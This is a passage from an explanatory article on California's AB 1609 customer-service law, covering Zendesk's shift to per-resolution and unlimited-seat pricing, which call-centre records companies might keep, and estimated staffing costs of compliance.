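Under per-resolution pricing, a company pays Zendesk nothing extra when it transfers a customer to a person, but it has to pay the agent. Sacra's investor research, *AI support agents vs help desk SaaS*, puts a typical AI resolution at about $1.40, roughly a tenth of the cost of having a person do it. Zendesk earns money only if the AI finishes the job, so it gains nothing from making it easy to reach a person. Gulrajani's *Zendesk Bets on AI That Solves, Not Just Deflects* notes that specialist AI suppliers have charged this way for years.

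A pricing change that Zendesk announced on November 12 may matter more for staffing. Software companies have usually charged for each "seat", meaning each agent who uses the system, at around $50 to $150 a month by Sacra's estimate. Zendesk's new plans include unlimited seats and charge for results instead. This would let a retailer put 17 store employees on the phones for an afternoon without buying 17 subscriptions, making surges cheaper to handle. Zendesk didn't present the change as a response to AB 1609. The announcement also cited the company's own survey, in which 84% of consumers said that human help should always be available.

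### Records worth keeping

The Reason Foundation argued in March that because AB 1609 doesn't require records of waiting times, prosecutors would have to rely on customers' complaints rather than verified data. It suggested that the law instead measure whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or by software. That would reward companies with good chatbots, but it would require even more data than a time limit, and someone would have to decide what counts as solved.

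Companies have their own reason to keep records, since whether they acted in good faith depends on the standards they used. The most useful records are the time of each request, the time an agent answered, each hold, and each appointment with a note of whether the agent called. Companies should also keep their forecasts and staffing plans, including those that turned out wrong, and each version of the chatbot's disclosure with the dates customers saw it. Four years is a sensible time to keep these records, because prosecutors have that long to bring a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

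Records can also hurt the company that keeps them. A log that shows the same long queue every Monday for a year would give a prosecutor strong evidence. But a company with no records would find it hard to prove that it had used any standards.

### What it may cost

No large company appears to have announced its preparations for AB 1609, and there seems to be no published estimate of the law's cost to businesses. Suppose each agent in the example costs $40 an hour, including benefits and equipment, and the company staffs each position ten hours a day, five days a week. Each extra position then costs about $104,000 a year. A company that already answers everyone might need one more, or none. If demand rose by 30%, Gartner's upper estimate, it would need six, at about $624,000 a year, or about 0.12% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

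The cost would be much higher for a company that now relies on customers giving up. If it has enough agents for only half of its requests, it may have to double their number or rely heavily on appointments, which also need agents. Finding and training new agents takes weeks or months. Retailers have the least time, because the law takes effect just as many people are returning holiday gifts, a surge they could hardly call unforeseen.
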